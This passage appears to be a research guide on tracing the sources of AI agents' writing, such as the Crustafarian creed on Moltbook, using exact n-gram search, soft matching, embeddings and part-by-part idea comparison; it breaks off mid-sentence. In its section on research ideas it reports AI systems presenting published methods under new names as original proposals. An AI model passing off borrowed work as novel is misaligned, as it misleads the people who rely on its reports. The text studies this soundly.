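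The study computed the index for human novels, poems and speeches, and for texts that models wrote from the opening sentence of each. The models included ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat and an early OLMo, and the corpus was RedPajama. When only exact matches were counted, the human index was higher than the models' average by 52.2% for novels, 31.1% for poems and 115.3% for speeches. Instructions such as "be bold and creative" made no significant difference to ChatGPT's score.

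Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, used a measure closer to what a search for precedents needs. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 everyday prompts, such as requests for a satire, a tutorial or a film review, and looked for the output in ten terabytes of web text from before March 2022. Their overlap rate is the share of output characters that belong to an exact match at least 50 characters long. They discounted words that a model could have copied from its prompt. A search on agents' posts needs the same step for everything in the agent's context.

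The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. For the human baseline, Aerni and colleagues used 1,000 short stories and 1,000 explanations from Reddit, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. All were posted after the models' training data ended, and none were in the web text. The median human overlap rate was zero for all three kinds of writing, while model medians reached 7.5%.

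The human average for film reviews was nonetheless over 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80%, 101 contained copies of older IMDb reviews and 21 were copied from other websites. A long exact match is therefore a good sign that a person has copied, too.

Short matches are much weaker evidence of copying. Nearly every text in the study, human or not, contained a match of 30 characters, while only about 2.5% of the models' texts contained one of 100. "The congregation is the cache" has 29 characters and "Memory is Sacred" has 16, so any writer's creed would normally contain a line of that length with a match. RenBot's "a religion for agents who refuse to die by truncation" has 53 characters, just above the study's threshold.

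Even 50-character matches included both common phrases and rare text. One model wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anybody might write. Another produced a fragment about the frequency of microwaves that appears on only a handful of web pages. The matching strings were also more predictable on average than the rest of the text, as measured with a small language model. Aerni and colleagues tested whether memorization contributed by asking for news articles about real events from before and after the models' training data ended. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so shared journalistic phrasing can't explain all of the overlap.

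The same control would work for creeds. A researcher could collect mottos and statements of belief that people wrote without AI help after July 2025, when the newest searchable crawl ends. If phrases from these matched the corpus as often as agents' phrases of the same length, ordinary English would be enough to explain the agents' matches.

All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact percentages are out of date. The newer work mostly questions how much exact matching can reveal. Davydov and colleagues compared text from SmolLM, a family of small open models, with all of the models' pretraining data, matching by meaning instead of wording. They concluded that the models reuse much longer stretches of text than n-gram studies had reported. They also found that post-training increased novelty, whereas Lu and colleagues found that it cut the Creativity Index by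 30.1% for exact matches. The two teams used different models and different measures. For slogans, where the exact words matter, Lu and colleagues' result is more relevant. It suggests that the post-trained models behind agents use stock phrases more than their pretrained versions do.

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether rare wording is also creative. They showed 26 professional writers short passages of fiction, half from the New Yorker and half by two OLMo models, and asked them to rate individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context. Rarer expressions were more likely to be creative, but about 91% of the ratings for the rarest quarter were still "not creative". GPT-5's "morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was among the expressions rejected in a smaller follow-up with newer models. The writers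 found "Even when you're here, you're not here" creative, although its wording was among the most predictable in the study. Likewise, a verse of agent-written scripture with no match may be unusual only because it makes little sense, and a tenet made of common words can still be a new idea in its setting.

### Which came first?

A model can have learned a phrase from a text only if the text existed before the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The cutoff can be well before the model's release. For the GPT and Claude versions that Aerni and colleagues tested, it came two to nine months before the version's date.

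Suppose a blog post from November 2025 contained "the congregation is the cache". It would be a precedent for the agents' line, which appeared in early 2026. But if the agent's model had a cutoff in mid-2025, its pretraining data could not have included the post. The phrase could have reached the agent only later, for example through a web page it read.

Corpora help with this because they have an end date. A crawl records the day each page was fetched, so the text is at least that old. Even a match in the July 2025 crawl may be too recent for some agents' models, and outsiders often don't know which model an agent used. A match in the Pile, which dates from 2020, is old enough for any model an OpenClaw agent is likely to run on.

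A corpus can also be too old. Lu and colleagues noted that GPT-4's text would look more original than it is when compared with RedPajama, which ends two years before GPT-4's cutoff. They instead built a substitute corpus from the output of three newer open models, assuming that models with similar training repeat similar patterns. Against that corpus, the human index for novels was 30.3% higher than GPT-4's. The substitute is useful for comparing originality, but it can't provide a precedent for GPT-4's text, because its own texts are no older.

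The opposite error is to mistake copies of the agents' own posts for the source of those posts. Moltbook is open to web crawlers, and *The Moltbook Files* found that about 13% of posts contained at least one link, most often to Moltbook itself. These links lead crawlers to more posts, so a corpus from 2026 could contain many copies of the tenets. Lu and colleagues faced a similar problem with famous human authors, whose books are all over the web, and removed every document that copied, quoted or cited the text under study. A search for precedents needs both this filter and a cutoff date.

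Agents' posts can also change the models that learn from them. In an experiment in *The Moltbook Files*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts. They did this at three strengths, and repeated the training with the same number of Reddit posts as a control. TruthfulQA is a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods:

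| Training | TruthfulQA score after Moltbook posts | TruthfulQA score after Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Low | 23.1 | 20.9 |
| Medium | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| High | 18.7 | 21.4 |

The Reddit control shows that most of the fall from 36.6 to 18.7 comes from training on social media posts of any kind, not from agents' writing in particular. In a second test, another model graded the answers for harmful attitudes, and the results were again broadly similar for the two sources. The researchers did not test whether the model had picked up Crustafarian beliefs. A simple test would be to ask the models trained on agents' writing to write a creed and compare it with one from the Reddit versions.

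A model with a training cutoff after January 2026 may have learned about the Book of Molt. If agents running on such a model start a religion of memory and molting, they may be repeating what the model learned. The same problem has affected the "spiritual bliss" vocabulary since May 2025, when Anthropic published an account of it. Claude Opus 4 could not have learned the vocabulary from that account, but later models could have, so their use of it is weaker evidence that the words arise without a prompt.

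### The word "Crustafarian"

The word "Crustafarian" is older than Moltbook, although a coined word seems to be an ideal search term because chance should almost never produce it. Green's Dictionary of Slang defines *crustafarian* as "a white person who deliberately adopts the lifestyle and image of a Rastafarian". It quotes the Independent Review of 19 November, which describes West Indian pensioners pushing past "the students and crustafarians". The citation ends in "15", which is probably a page number, as in the dictionary's other newspaper citations, and not a year. The entry was online by 2025, before the religion existed.

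This exact match on a rare word predates the agents' use of it, but it is a poor candidate for the source. The older word has nothing to do with lobsters or religious doctrine. Its first part probably comes from "crusty", British slang for a scruffy traveller or protester, while the agents' version clearly plays on "crustacean". The entry shows that "Crustafarian" existed before 2026, but not that the founding agent's model had learned the word or that it influenced the choice of name.

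Older words with the same ending are more relevant. Word Spy traces *trustafarian*, someone who lives a bohemian life on a trust fund, to 1992. "Pastafarian" is a closer parallel because it names a follower of the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody religion that Bobby Henderson started in 2005. Anyone who knows the word can name a comic religion by adding "-afarian" to its emblem. Here the emblem came from OpenClaw's lobster theme, which predates the religion. A dated use of "Pastafarian" thus shows that this pattern was available to people and models. It can't show that the agent, or a person prompting it, had Pastafarianism in mind, since "Rastafarian" and "crustacean" would be enough to produce the name.

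Different people could also easily think of the pun independently. Barry Popik's *If a crab were employed in a pizza parlor* records "crust station" jokes about crabs and pizza on Twitter in March and June 2014 and on Reddit in 2017. The dates alone don't show whether the later jokers copied the earlier ones or thought of the joke themselves. The same uncertainty would apply to most earlier uses of "Crustafarian", no matter how many a search found.

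A search for more of them needs to include the first letter, unlike the earlier query for "eartbeat is prayer", because "rustafarian" also matches "trustafarian" and would inflate the count. Searching infini-gram mini for "Crustafarian" and "crustafarian" avoids this and also catches "Crustafarians" and "Crustafarianism". The most valuable find would be a page from before 2026 that used the word for a religion of crabs or lobsters. It would match the agents' name in both wording and idea, which would make coincidence harder to argue, though two people, or a person and a model, could still have thought of such a simple pun independently.

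## How are reworded versions found?

An exact search for "The Soul is Mutable" can't find an old sermon that contains "the soul is changeable". An AND query for "soul" and "mutable" also misses it, because the sermon doesn't use the word "mutable". Searching for every combination of synonyms soon becomes impractical, since a four-word line with ten alternatives for each word has 10,000 versions.

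Two kinds of search can find reworded versions without such a list. Soft matching compares a line with the corpus word by word and accepts similar words in the same positions. Semantic retrieval compares whole passages by overall meaning.

### Similar words in the same order

Soft matching depends on word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that a program computes from the surroundings in which a word appears in a large body of text. Words with similar surroundings, such as "gold" and "silver", get similar lists. The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

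```
cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)
```

The result is 1 when the directions are identical and about 0 when the words have nothing to do with each other.

*SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) is a search engine built on this idea. For each word in the query, it finds every similar word in its vocabulary, then looks for places in the corpus where these words appear in the right order. A search for "Theorem 1" also returns "Lemma 5", and a search for "John was born in" returns "Edward had died in". The slow vector arithmetic involves only the vocabulary, so searching 3.4 billion English words took less than a tenth of a second. But search time grows with the corpus, and the program later failed on corpora of more than 50 billion tokens.

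Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, extended soft matching to 1.4 trillion tokens. They replaced the original index with a sorted one, related to the suffix array behind infini-gram. A sorted index is very fast, but it looks up only one phrase at a time, and a query has a huge number of possible rewordings. Their program therefore builds the rewordings one word at a time and drops each one as soon as it turns out not to occur in the corpus. For the query "olympics gold medal", it works like this:

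1. It lists the words that are similar enough to "olympics", looks each one up in the corpus and drops those that never occur.
2. It extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold" and drops every two-word phrase that the corpus doesn't contain.
3. It extends the remaining phrases with words similar to "medal" and drops the absent ones again.

This loses no real matches, because a phrase can't occur in a corpus that lacks its first two words. It also saves a lot of work. In a test on 8.6 billion tokens, a typical five-word query had about 75,000 sufficiently similar rewordings, but only about 49 of them occurred in the corpus.

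### How the similarity score works

SoftMatcha 2 combines the cosine similarities of the word pairs, c₁, c₂ and so on, into one score:

```
similarity = 1 − log_β( 1 + Σ (β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1) ),   with β = 10,000
```

Yoneda and colleagues give the example of "gold medal" and "bronze medals". The cosine similarity is 0.63 for "gold" and "bronze", and 0.85 for "medal" and "medals". The calculation then runs as follows:

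```
gold / bronze:    10,000^0.37 − 1  ≈ 29.2
medal / medals:   10,000^0.15 − 1  ≈  3.0
1 + 29.2 + 3.0                     ≈ 33.2
log of 33.2 to base 10,000         ≈  0.38
similarity = 1 − 0.38              ≈  0.62
```

The score is only just below that of the worse pair, 0.63. The original SoftMatcha used the lowest value as the score, so "gold medal" and "gold medals" scored the same for the query "silver medal". Subtracting both shortfalls, 0.37 and 0.15, from 1 would give 0.48, which penalises several small changes too heavily. In the formula, the worst pair has the most effect on the score, but the others still lower it a little.

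If only one word differs, all the other pairs contribute zero and the score equals the cosine similarity of the changed pair. "The soul is changeable" therefore scores the same against "The Soul is Mutable" as "changeable" does against "mutable". Adding identical words on either side would not raise the score, although a reader would take a long run of identical words as a sign of copying.

For each added or dropped word, the program multiplies the score by exp(−v/γ), where v measures how informative the word is and γ grows with the length of the query. Words such as "the" and "of" have a small v, so adding or dropping them lowers the score only a little. For the query "importance of the machine learning", the version without "the" scores 0.854. The same formula gives about 0.82 for "heartbeat is prayer" as a match for the tenet "The Heartbeat is Prayer", which is one word shorter than the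 first query and so has a smaller γ.

Adding or dropping a more informative word lowers the score far more. The word with the fiftieth-lowest v would reduce the score on a five-word query to 37% of its value, and the program normally discards anything below 0.45. So on short queries, a word or punctuation mark can be added or dropped only if it is one of a few dozen very common ones. "Memory is sacred" should match "memory, is sacred" but probably not "memory is deeply sacred".

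### What soft matching adds to exact search

The main tests used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. Half of the 400 test queries took less than 90 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 278. The index, including the text, takes up 21.6 terabytes. The public demonstration page searches a smaller English corpus of about 100 billion tokens, so finding nothing there is much weaker evidence that no source exists.

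Of the 400 queries, 12.3% had no match in infini-gram, 5.8% had none in SoftMatcha 2's exact search, and 2.3% had none in its soft search. Much of the improvement therefore comes from ignoring capitalization and treating a word the same way wherever it appears. Infini-gram does neither, which is part of why it can report no matches for phrases that are in the data.

In a more demanding test, Yoneda and colleagues looked for leaks, which are questions from benchmarks used to grade language models that also appear in training data. They split each of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks into overlapping runs of ten tokens, and flagged a question if at least 80% of its runs had a match scoring 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 questions and soft matching added 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks.

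In 18 of the 29, the wording had changed slightly. One question began "The difference between dc and ac in electric circuits", and a web page had the same sentence without the "in". The other 11 were the same question with different numbers, such as a problem about two numbers that sum to 25 on the test and 139 on the web. In the same way, a creed can keep the sentences of an older text and change the particulars.

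Soft matching found about a tenth more matches than exact matching, but seven of its 36 additions were wrong, even though each match had to cover most of a question. A three-word tenet gives much less text to compare, so the share of false matches would probably be higher.

Yoneda and colleagues also tested heavier rewording. They took sentences of 20 to 50 words from 10,000 web documents, had GPT-5.4 rewrite them with new vocabulary and phrasing, and checked whether each method ranked the original document first:

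| Method | Original document ranked first |
|---|---|
| infini-gram (exact runs of four words) | 65.5% |
| SoftMatcha | 74.5% |
| BM25 | 82.8% |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 84.3% |
| SoftMatcha 2, with rare words counting more | 85.8% |

BM25, the keyword method OLMoTrace uses for ranking, came within three points of the best method, so an ordinary keyword search is a sensible first step for a whole page of scripture. A real search would be much harder than this test, however, because a training corpus has billions of documents instead of 10,000, and many more of them would resemble any given sentence.

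Soft matching has two weaknesses that matter for creeds. It replaces one word with one word, so it can't connect "U.S." with "United States", or "memory" with "what we remember". It also treats opposites such as "love" and "hate" as similar, because they appear in similar contexts. In a German corpus, a search for "I love books, but" gave "I hate books" a score of 0.54, above the usual cut-off, so a search for a tenet may well return a sentence that denies it.

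### When every "Lord" becomes "the Claw"

People who reuse a text often keep its sentences and change the names. Programmers do this constantly. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this impairs OLMoTrace. They took fragments of 7 to 480 tokens from code files. In each fragment, every word that had more than three letters and appeared more than twice had a 20% chance of being replaced throughout by a random string. This imitates a model that copies code but renames the variables. They then tested whether each method could find the original file among 100,000.

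The table gives the mean reciprocal rank as a percentage. This is the average score across searches, where a search scores 1 if the right file comes first, one half if second, one third if third, and so on. The hybrid method is the researchers' own.

| Length of fragment (tokens) | OLMoTrace | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
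| 120 | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| 240 | 59.1 | 98.2 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace looks for identical runs of tokens, and every renamed variable breaks one. A seven-token fragment rarely contains a renamed word, so it usually still matches. A 60-token fragment contains about 16 names on average, and renaming some of them leaves short matching pieces that many files share.

The hybrid method first uses vectors to find the 100 most similar files, then compares overlapping sequences of five characters. Renaming changes only the sequences that include part of the name. The method's scores are the same as those Gurioli and colleagues report for a mixture of renamed and unchanged fragments, so the gap may be slightly overstated. But renaming had little effect on the hybrid method in their other tests, which suggests that most of the gap is real.

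A made-up prayer shows how this would affect a search for the sources of a creed. The blessing in the sixth chapter of Numbers, in the King James Bible, names the Lord three times. Suppose an agent posted the blessing with "Claw" in place of each "Lord". An exact search for the whole prayer would find nothing, but the text between the names would be unchanged, and searching for the eleven words "make his face shine upon thee, and be gracious unto thee" would lead to the Bible. If the agent had instead adapted a litany with lines like "Lord, hear us" and "Lord, keep us", an exact search could match only "hear us" and "keep us", which are too common to identify a source.

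Soft matching would not help with either prayer. When one word in a line changes, the line's score is the similarity between the old word and the new one, and "lord" and "claw" are unlikely to have similar vectors. Comparing short runs of characters works much better. Without spaces and punctuation, the blessing has 126 overlapping runs of five characters. The three new names change 23 of them and leave the other 103, or 82%, unchanged.

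A search for the source of a suspected adaptation works best without the names. The ClawHub verse about the Prompt and the Void still contains "In the beginning was the". An infini-gram query for the words that usually follow this phrase should list "Word" near the top, which points to John's Gospel.

### Comparing whole passages

Semantic retrieval represents each passage as a single vector, called an embedding. The neural network that computes embeddings is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together. To search a corpus, a program splits it into passages, computes an embedding for each, and returns the passages whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. This method can match "Memory is Sacred" to a paragraph about the duty to remember that uses neither "memory" nor "sacred".

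However, texts on the same subject also get similar embeddings, which is why Deguchi and colleagues call the method "coarse". A query about holy memory may return a war memorial's website, a grief counsellor's blog and a page on Jewish remembrance, even if none of them contains anything like the tenet.

Davydov and colleagues applied semantic retrieval to the entire pretraining corpus of SmolLM and its successor SmolLM2, the small open models mentioned earlier. They define the semantic novelty of an output y as its distance from the closest text d in the training corpus C:

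```
novelty(y) = min over d in C of [ 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)) ]
```

Here φ is the network that turns a text into an embedding. A close paraphrase of a training passage has a novelty near 0, however different its words are. The formula alone is not enough, because embeddings are imperfect and short texts behave differently from long ones, so the procedure has three stages.

In the first stage, the researchers cut the corpus into passages of 512 tokens, overlapping by 50 tokens so that fewer ideas are split. For each output, they then retrieved the 100 passages with the closest embeddings as candidates. To check that 100 was enough, they looked at where the eventual best match ranked among them. It was usually in the top 20 and rarely near the bottom.

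The second stage reranks the candidates with ColBERTv2, a slower model that compares two texts token by token. The program cuts the output into pieces at ten different lengths, from 50 to 500 tokens, because a text may copy single sentences without copying the argument of a whole page. At each length, it keeps the best score for each piece.

The third stage divides these scores by a human baseline. Human writing that is certainly not in the corpus still gets fairly high similarity scores, and the scores change with the length and subject of the text. Davydov and colleagues therefore put comparable human texts through the same stages and took the median score at each length:

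```
calibrated score = score of the model's text ÷ median score of human text
```

Suppose a page of agent-written scripture scores 18, and human-written creeds of the same length from outside the corpus have a median score of 15. The calibrated score is 18/15, or 1.2, so the scripture is closer to the corpus than a typical human creed is. A score of 1 means the two are equally close, and a lower score means the agents' text is more novel.

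### What the SmolLM study found

Besides the reuse of long passages mentioned earlier, the study found that the prompt affected how closely the models followed their training data. Their text was closer to the corpus when they had nothing to continue than when they continued 1,000 tokens of human writing. When continuing human writing, SmolLM scored close to 1, the same as a human. An agent on Moltbook always writes with posts and files in its context, so a fair human baseline should also consist of replies or continuations.

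The second finding was that closeness to the corpus depended on the subject. Correct answers to school mathematics problems stayed close to it because there are few ways to write out a simple calculation. Rewritten texts and answers to general questions were further from it. Religious language may be more like mathematics in this respect, since so many creeds share the same set phrases, but testing this would require a baseline of human creeds.

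The third finding was that novelty rose after post-training. When asked what happens to swallowed gum, the pretrained SmolLM2 said that swallowing gum is not harmful, an answer that scored 4.88. The post-trained version gave a longer warning about blockages, which scored 0.51. As with short exact matches, a high score for one short sentence is weak evidence of copying. A person compared 149 such pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer, and agreed with the scores about which was more novel in 83% of cases.

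The method also has weaknesses that would affect a search for a creed's sources:

- The first stage favours passages in which the relevant sentence comes early. In a test on 9,518 documents, a sentence at the end of a passage ranked about one place lower on average, which matters little when the program keeps 100 candidates.
- Nonsense counts as novel because nothing in the corpus resembles it. The researchers removed incoherent texts from a small sample, up to 16% of them for one model, and the overall pattern stayed the same.
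- The choice of human baseline can change the order of the results. With a different set of human answers, two of the post-trained models swapped places.

Davydov and colleagues warn against using the scores to identify a text's source, because they are averages that describe how a model behaves in general. The first stage alone can still find candidate passages to read. The team has published its corpus passages and embeddings, which total about 20 terabytes and took about 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to produce. A researcher could search them for passages resembling the Book of Molt with a small fraction of that computing time. The result would apply to SmolLM's training data, which overlaps with that of other models because much of it comes from the public web.

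The book's 32 verses are long enough for this, but its five tenets are too short. Each tenet has only a handful of tokens, and the shortest length in the study is 50.

### Moltbook posts and Reddit posts

Embeddings can also show how far agents' writing as a whole is from human writing. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) compared 13.5 million Moltbook posts and comments, from the site's opening until mid-June 2026, with 10 million from Reddit, made up of a million posts and a million comments from each month from January to May. An OpenAI model turned each item into a vector of 3,072 numbers.

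For each item x by an agent, the researchers found the five Reddit authors with the most similar items from the same month. The agent's distance from human writing in a given week is the average over all n of its items:

```
distance = (1 ÷ 5n) × Σ over items x, Σ over its 5 nearest authors' items y, of [ 1 − cos(x, y) ]
```

Identical texts have a distance of 0, and two unrelated posts by different Reddit users have a distance of about 0.89. The agents' writing averaged 0.47 from Reddit, slightly more than the 0.43 that Reddit users averaged from one another but far less than the distance between unrelated posts.

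The difference of 0.04 is smaller than the effect of changing the size of the comparison sample. When Lai and colleagues compared Reddit users with a pool of 250,000 items instead of the full two million for the month, the users' average distance from one another rose from 0.43 to 0.50. Distances are comparable only if the collections searched are the same size, because a larger collection is more likely to contain close matches. A creed will therefore look more original when compared with a small corpus than with a large one.

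Lai and colleagues also warn that the distance reflects topic, genre, length and the typical phrasing of language models, as well as novelty. Agents on Moltbook write a lot about memory, context windows and their owners, and this alone would put their posts at some distance from Reddit, even if every idea in them were borrowed.

The agents resembled one another much more than Reddit users did. Their average distance from their five nearest fellow agents was 0.32, compared with 0.50 for Reddit users on the same measure. Many agents may therefore express the same doctrine in similar words because agents generally write alike, so the similar wording is weak evidence that they adopted the doctrine from a shared source.

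Interviews with owners suggest one reason some agents were more distinctive. One owner, whose agent ranked high on all the measures, had given it theology, an invented pseudo-religion and slug biology to work with. A corpus search on that agent's posts could find the theology in old books and miss that it came more directly from the owner.

The Reddit posts date from the same months as the agents' posts, so this comparison is not a search for precedents. If the Reddit posts came from before the models' training cutoffs, the same method would search for precedents by returning the five closest older posts by different people for each line of scripture.

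Other research on Moltbook lacks any human comparison. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, used a language model to check 1,706 posts for claims about agents as a group, such as "we agents" followed by a statement of what agents are owed. They found such claims in posts by only 26 of 227 authors, and two authors produced 44% of them. They call the lack of comparable Reddit posts the study's "single most-important external-validity gap". People on forums about AI may make such claims about their own groups just as often, so these figures don't show whether the agents' claims are unusual.

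Searching for a random sample of posts may mostly test the phrases of a few accounts, as the two prolific authors show. Taking a fixed number of posts from each author avoids this.

### Which method finds which sentence?

The table shows how each method should handle five invented older versions of "Memory is Sacred". The predictions follow from how the methods work.

| Older sentence | Exact search | Soft matching | Semantic retrieval |
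|---|---|---|---|
| "To our people, memory is sacred." | finds it | finds it | finds it if the whole passage is about memory |
| "Memory is holy." | misses it | finds it if the vectors of "holy" and "sacred" are close enough | finds it if the whole passage is about memory |
| "What we remember, we must never profane." | misses it | misses it | finds it if the whole passage is about memory |
| "Water is sacred." | ignores it | may return it as a false match | probably ignores it |
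| "Memory is cheap." | ignores it | may return it as a false match | may return it as a false match |

Semantic retrieval can miss even an exact match. An embedding represents a passage of several hundred tokens, so one sentence about memory in a long article on pottery hardly affects it. Exact search doesn't have this problem, so it is worth running first even when rewording seems likely. None of the three methods will find an older text that shares neither wording nor topic with the tenet.

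### Checking a match by eye

A similarity score only ranks candidates, so a person still has to read them. The simplest check is to write the two texts one above the other and mark each word as the same, replaced, added or dropped. In the ClawHub verse, "Prompt" replaces "Word" both times, and the rest of the Gospel's frame is in the same order. A consistent replacement like this is strong evidence of adaptation, because a writer who didn't know the Gospel would be very unlikely to produce the same frame with one word repeated in the same two places.

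The next step is to compare the words the two texts share. "Water is sacred" shares "is sacred" with the tenet, but so do thousands of unrelated sentences. The sentence about what "we must never profane" shares no important word with the tenet but expresses nearly the same demand. Small words such as "not", "never" and "without" need particular attention, because a single one can reverse the meaning with little effect on the score. "Serve with subservience" differs from the Crustafarian tenet by one common word and means the opposite.

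The best match deserves a careful reading if it is clearly closer to the tenet than the next twenty passages are. If all twenty are about as close, the tenet is a common idea, and naming the top result as its source would be arbitrary. The control suggested for exact matches, a few human creeds of the same length, works here too.

It helps if the reader doesn't know which passages the search returned. A colleague can mix the best matches with random passages on the same subject and ask the reader to pick out those that resemble the tenet. If the reader can't tell the matches from the random passages, the search has found only a shared topic.

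Language models are a doubtful substitute for human readers here. Gurioli and colleagues had three models rate how likely it was that a code fragment came from a given file, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models all gave the same rating to only 44% of 1,262 pairs. Their main judge model was less certain about fragments of 7 to 30 tokens than about longer ones, even when the file was the true source. Cha and Kim asked a second model to check 50 posts in which the first had found a strong group claim, and it agreed on only 19. Most slogans are shorter than 30 tokens, so two careful readers may also disagree about them. A published match should therefore include both texts in full so that others can judge.

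## How can borrowing be recognised when only the idea or the structure is shared?

A reader can compare a verse of agent scripture with the Gospel of John word by word, but this doesn't work for the rule that the first 64 agents to join the Church of Molt became its prophets, because an older religion with the same arrangement would describe it in other words, with a different title and number. Most parts of an institution are like this, so a search for precedents has to compare the arrangements themselves.

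The closest evidence on how well this works comes from several teams that checked whether the ideas in AI-written research proposals had already been published.

### Borrowed research ideas

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts on language technology to examine 50 research documents written by AI systems. Of these, 36 were new proposals on subjects the experts knew well, and 14 were examples that earlier projects had published to demonstrate their systems. The study told the experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source, then score each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the whole method matched one or two earlier papers part by part, a 4 meant much of it was a mixture of two or three earlier works, and a 1 meant it was completely original.

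Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers who wrote the suspected sources about every document scored 4 or 5, and adjusted the scores based on their replies. The researchers confirmed high scores for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Another six had high scores that were not confirmed because the researchers could not be reached, and counting them raises the share to 36%.

One confirmed case, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposes a way to estimate how confident a language model is in its answers. Its steps match those of a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun one for one, but have new names. The 2023 paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are linked, becomes a "resonance graph". Reviewers in an earlier study had assessed the same proposal for novelty and feasibility without noticing the resemblance.

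The instruction to assume plagiarism probably raised some scores, since researchers whose work was the suspected source lowered four of them by two points or more. The experts also rated no proposals written by people, so the study can't show whether AI systems borrow more than researchers do.

In a second experiment, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as new-looking proposals, and tested whether two language models could detect the copying:

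| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models could usually recognise a copy when given both texts, but they often failed to find the source. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers partly by embedding, detected none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. The models are two years old, and newer ones may search better. Even so, these results suggest putting most of the effort into collecting candidate sources, for example by asking historians of religion what a creed reminds them of.

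*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) comes closest to a reply. It accepts the concern about plagiarism when a model answers a single prompt, but argues that systems working in several steps are different. Six experts rated the novelty of such systems' plans, with averages of 4.00 out of 5 in some subjects and 3.20 in chemistry and biotechnology. However, the study ran no plagiarism check, and novelty ratings had failed to expose the "resonance graph". *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) gives some reason to distrust such ratings. In that study, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out an idea written by an expert or a model. Once reviewers saw the results, their novelty scores fell significantly more for the models' ideas than for the experts'.

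### Comparing ideas part by part

ClaimNov, a newer program described in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compares the parts of an idea separately. It splits a proposal into one to four claims and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result. It then looks for similar claims of the same kind in earlier papers, and a language model rates how far each one covers the new claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). A stronger model uses all the ratings to judge whether the proposal is new.

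The team tested ClaimNov on 380 disguised versions of 95 published papers. At most 2% of the six-word runs in each disguised version could come from the original, so a search for exact matches would have found little. With the originals in the collection, ClaimNov rejected 367 of the disguised versions and named the right source for 366. When the team removed the originals, it rejected only 18. Another checker rejected all 380 with the originals present but still rejected 359 without them, so its first result was almost no evidence that it could recognise borrowing.

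This test was easier than a real search, because each collection held about 20 papers and the source was normally one of them. The same model also wrote the disguises and made the final decisions. But removing the suspected source is a useful check on any claim of borrowing, because a likeness that is only general will still be found without that source.

### A procedure for institutions

The same approach can work for an institution if the labels change:

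1. Write a plain outline of the institution without its names. "The first 64 members hold office and may add to the sacred text" keeps the structure and drops the prophets and the lobster.
2. Split the outline into features by asking who decides, how one joins, what is punished, what is sacred and how the rules can change.
3. Search for each feature separately, then for the whole outline.
4. Give the best candidates, in the same plain form, to coders who don't know which one is the suspected source.
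5. Remove the best candidate and repeat the search.

*IdeaLens*, a 2026 detector, offers some support for the first step. It estimates whether a person or an AI supplied a text's ideas, regardless of who wrote the sentences. Its developers trained it on outlines reworded to remove the original phrasing. It correctly attributed 94.7% of AI-written documents based on human ideas, compared with 43.8% for Pangram, a detector that relies on wording. IdeaLens can't identify the particular source of an idea.

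For the third step, keyword search and embedding search are both useful, because keyword search more easily finds the source of an explicitly borrowed part, while embedding search more easily finds a work that resembles the whole. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues inserted one published idea into each of 100 new proposals, a keyword search with the whole proposal ranked the right paper first in 74 cases, and an embedding search did so in 7. For 160 papers whose reviewers had complained that an earlier paper already made one of their claims, the embedding search ranked that earlier paper first in 37% of cases and the keyword search in 26%.

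Some shared features are much better evidence than others. One way to allow for this is to describe a comparison group of 100 religions and give each feature a weight:

```
weight = ln(100 ÷ number of religions in the group with the feature)
```

Suppose that, of 100 religions, 80 began with a revelation, 60 have a numbered creed, and two reserved offices for the first people to join. If each feature's weight is the natural logarithm of 100 divided by the number of religions that have it, the weights are 0.22, 0.51 and 3.91. A religion that shares only the rule about offices with the AI agents' religion is then a far better candidate for its source than one that shares both the revelation and the creed, which together score 0.73. The weights shouldn't simply be added when features tend to occur together, as prophets and scripture do.

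The coders can use Gupta and Pruthi's scale, with randomly chosen religions mixed in as decoys. Their agreement needs a correction for chance. Suppose that two coders judge 100 pairs, each calls 20 of them alike, and they agree on 80 pairs. Two people who marked 20 pairs at random would agree on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

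```
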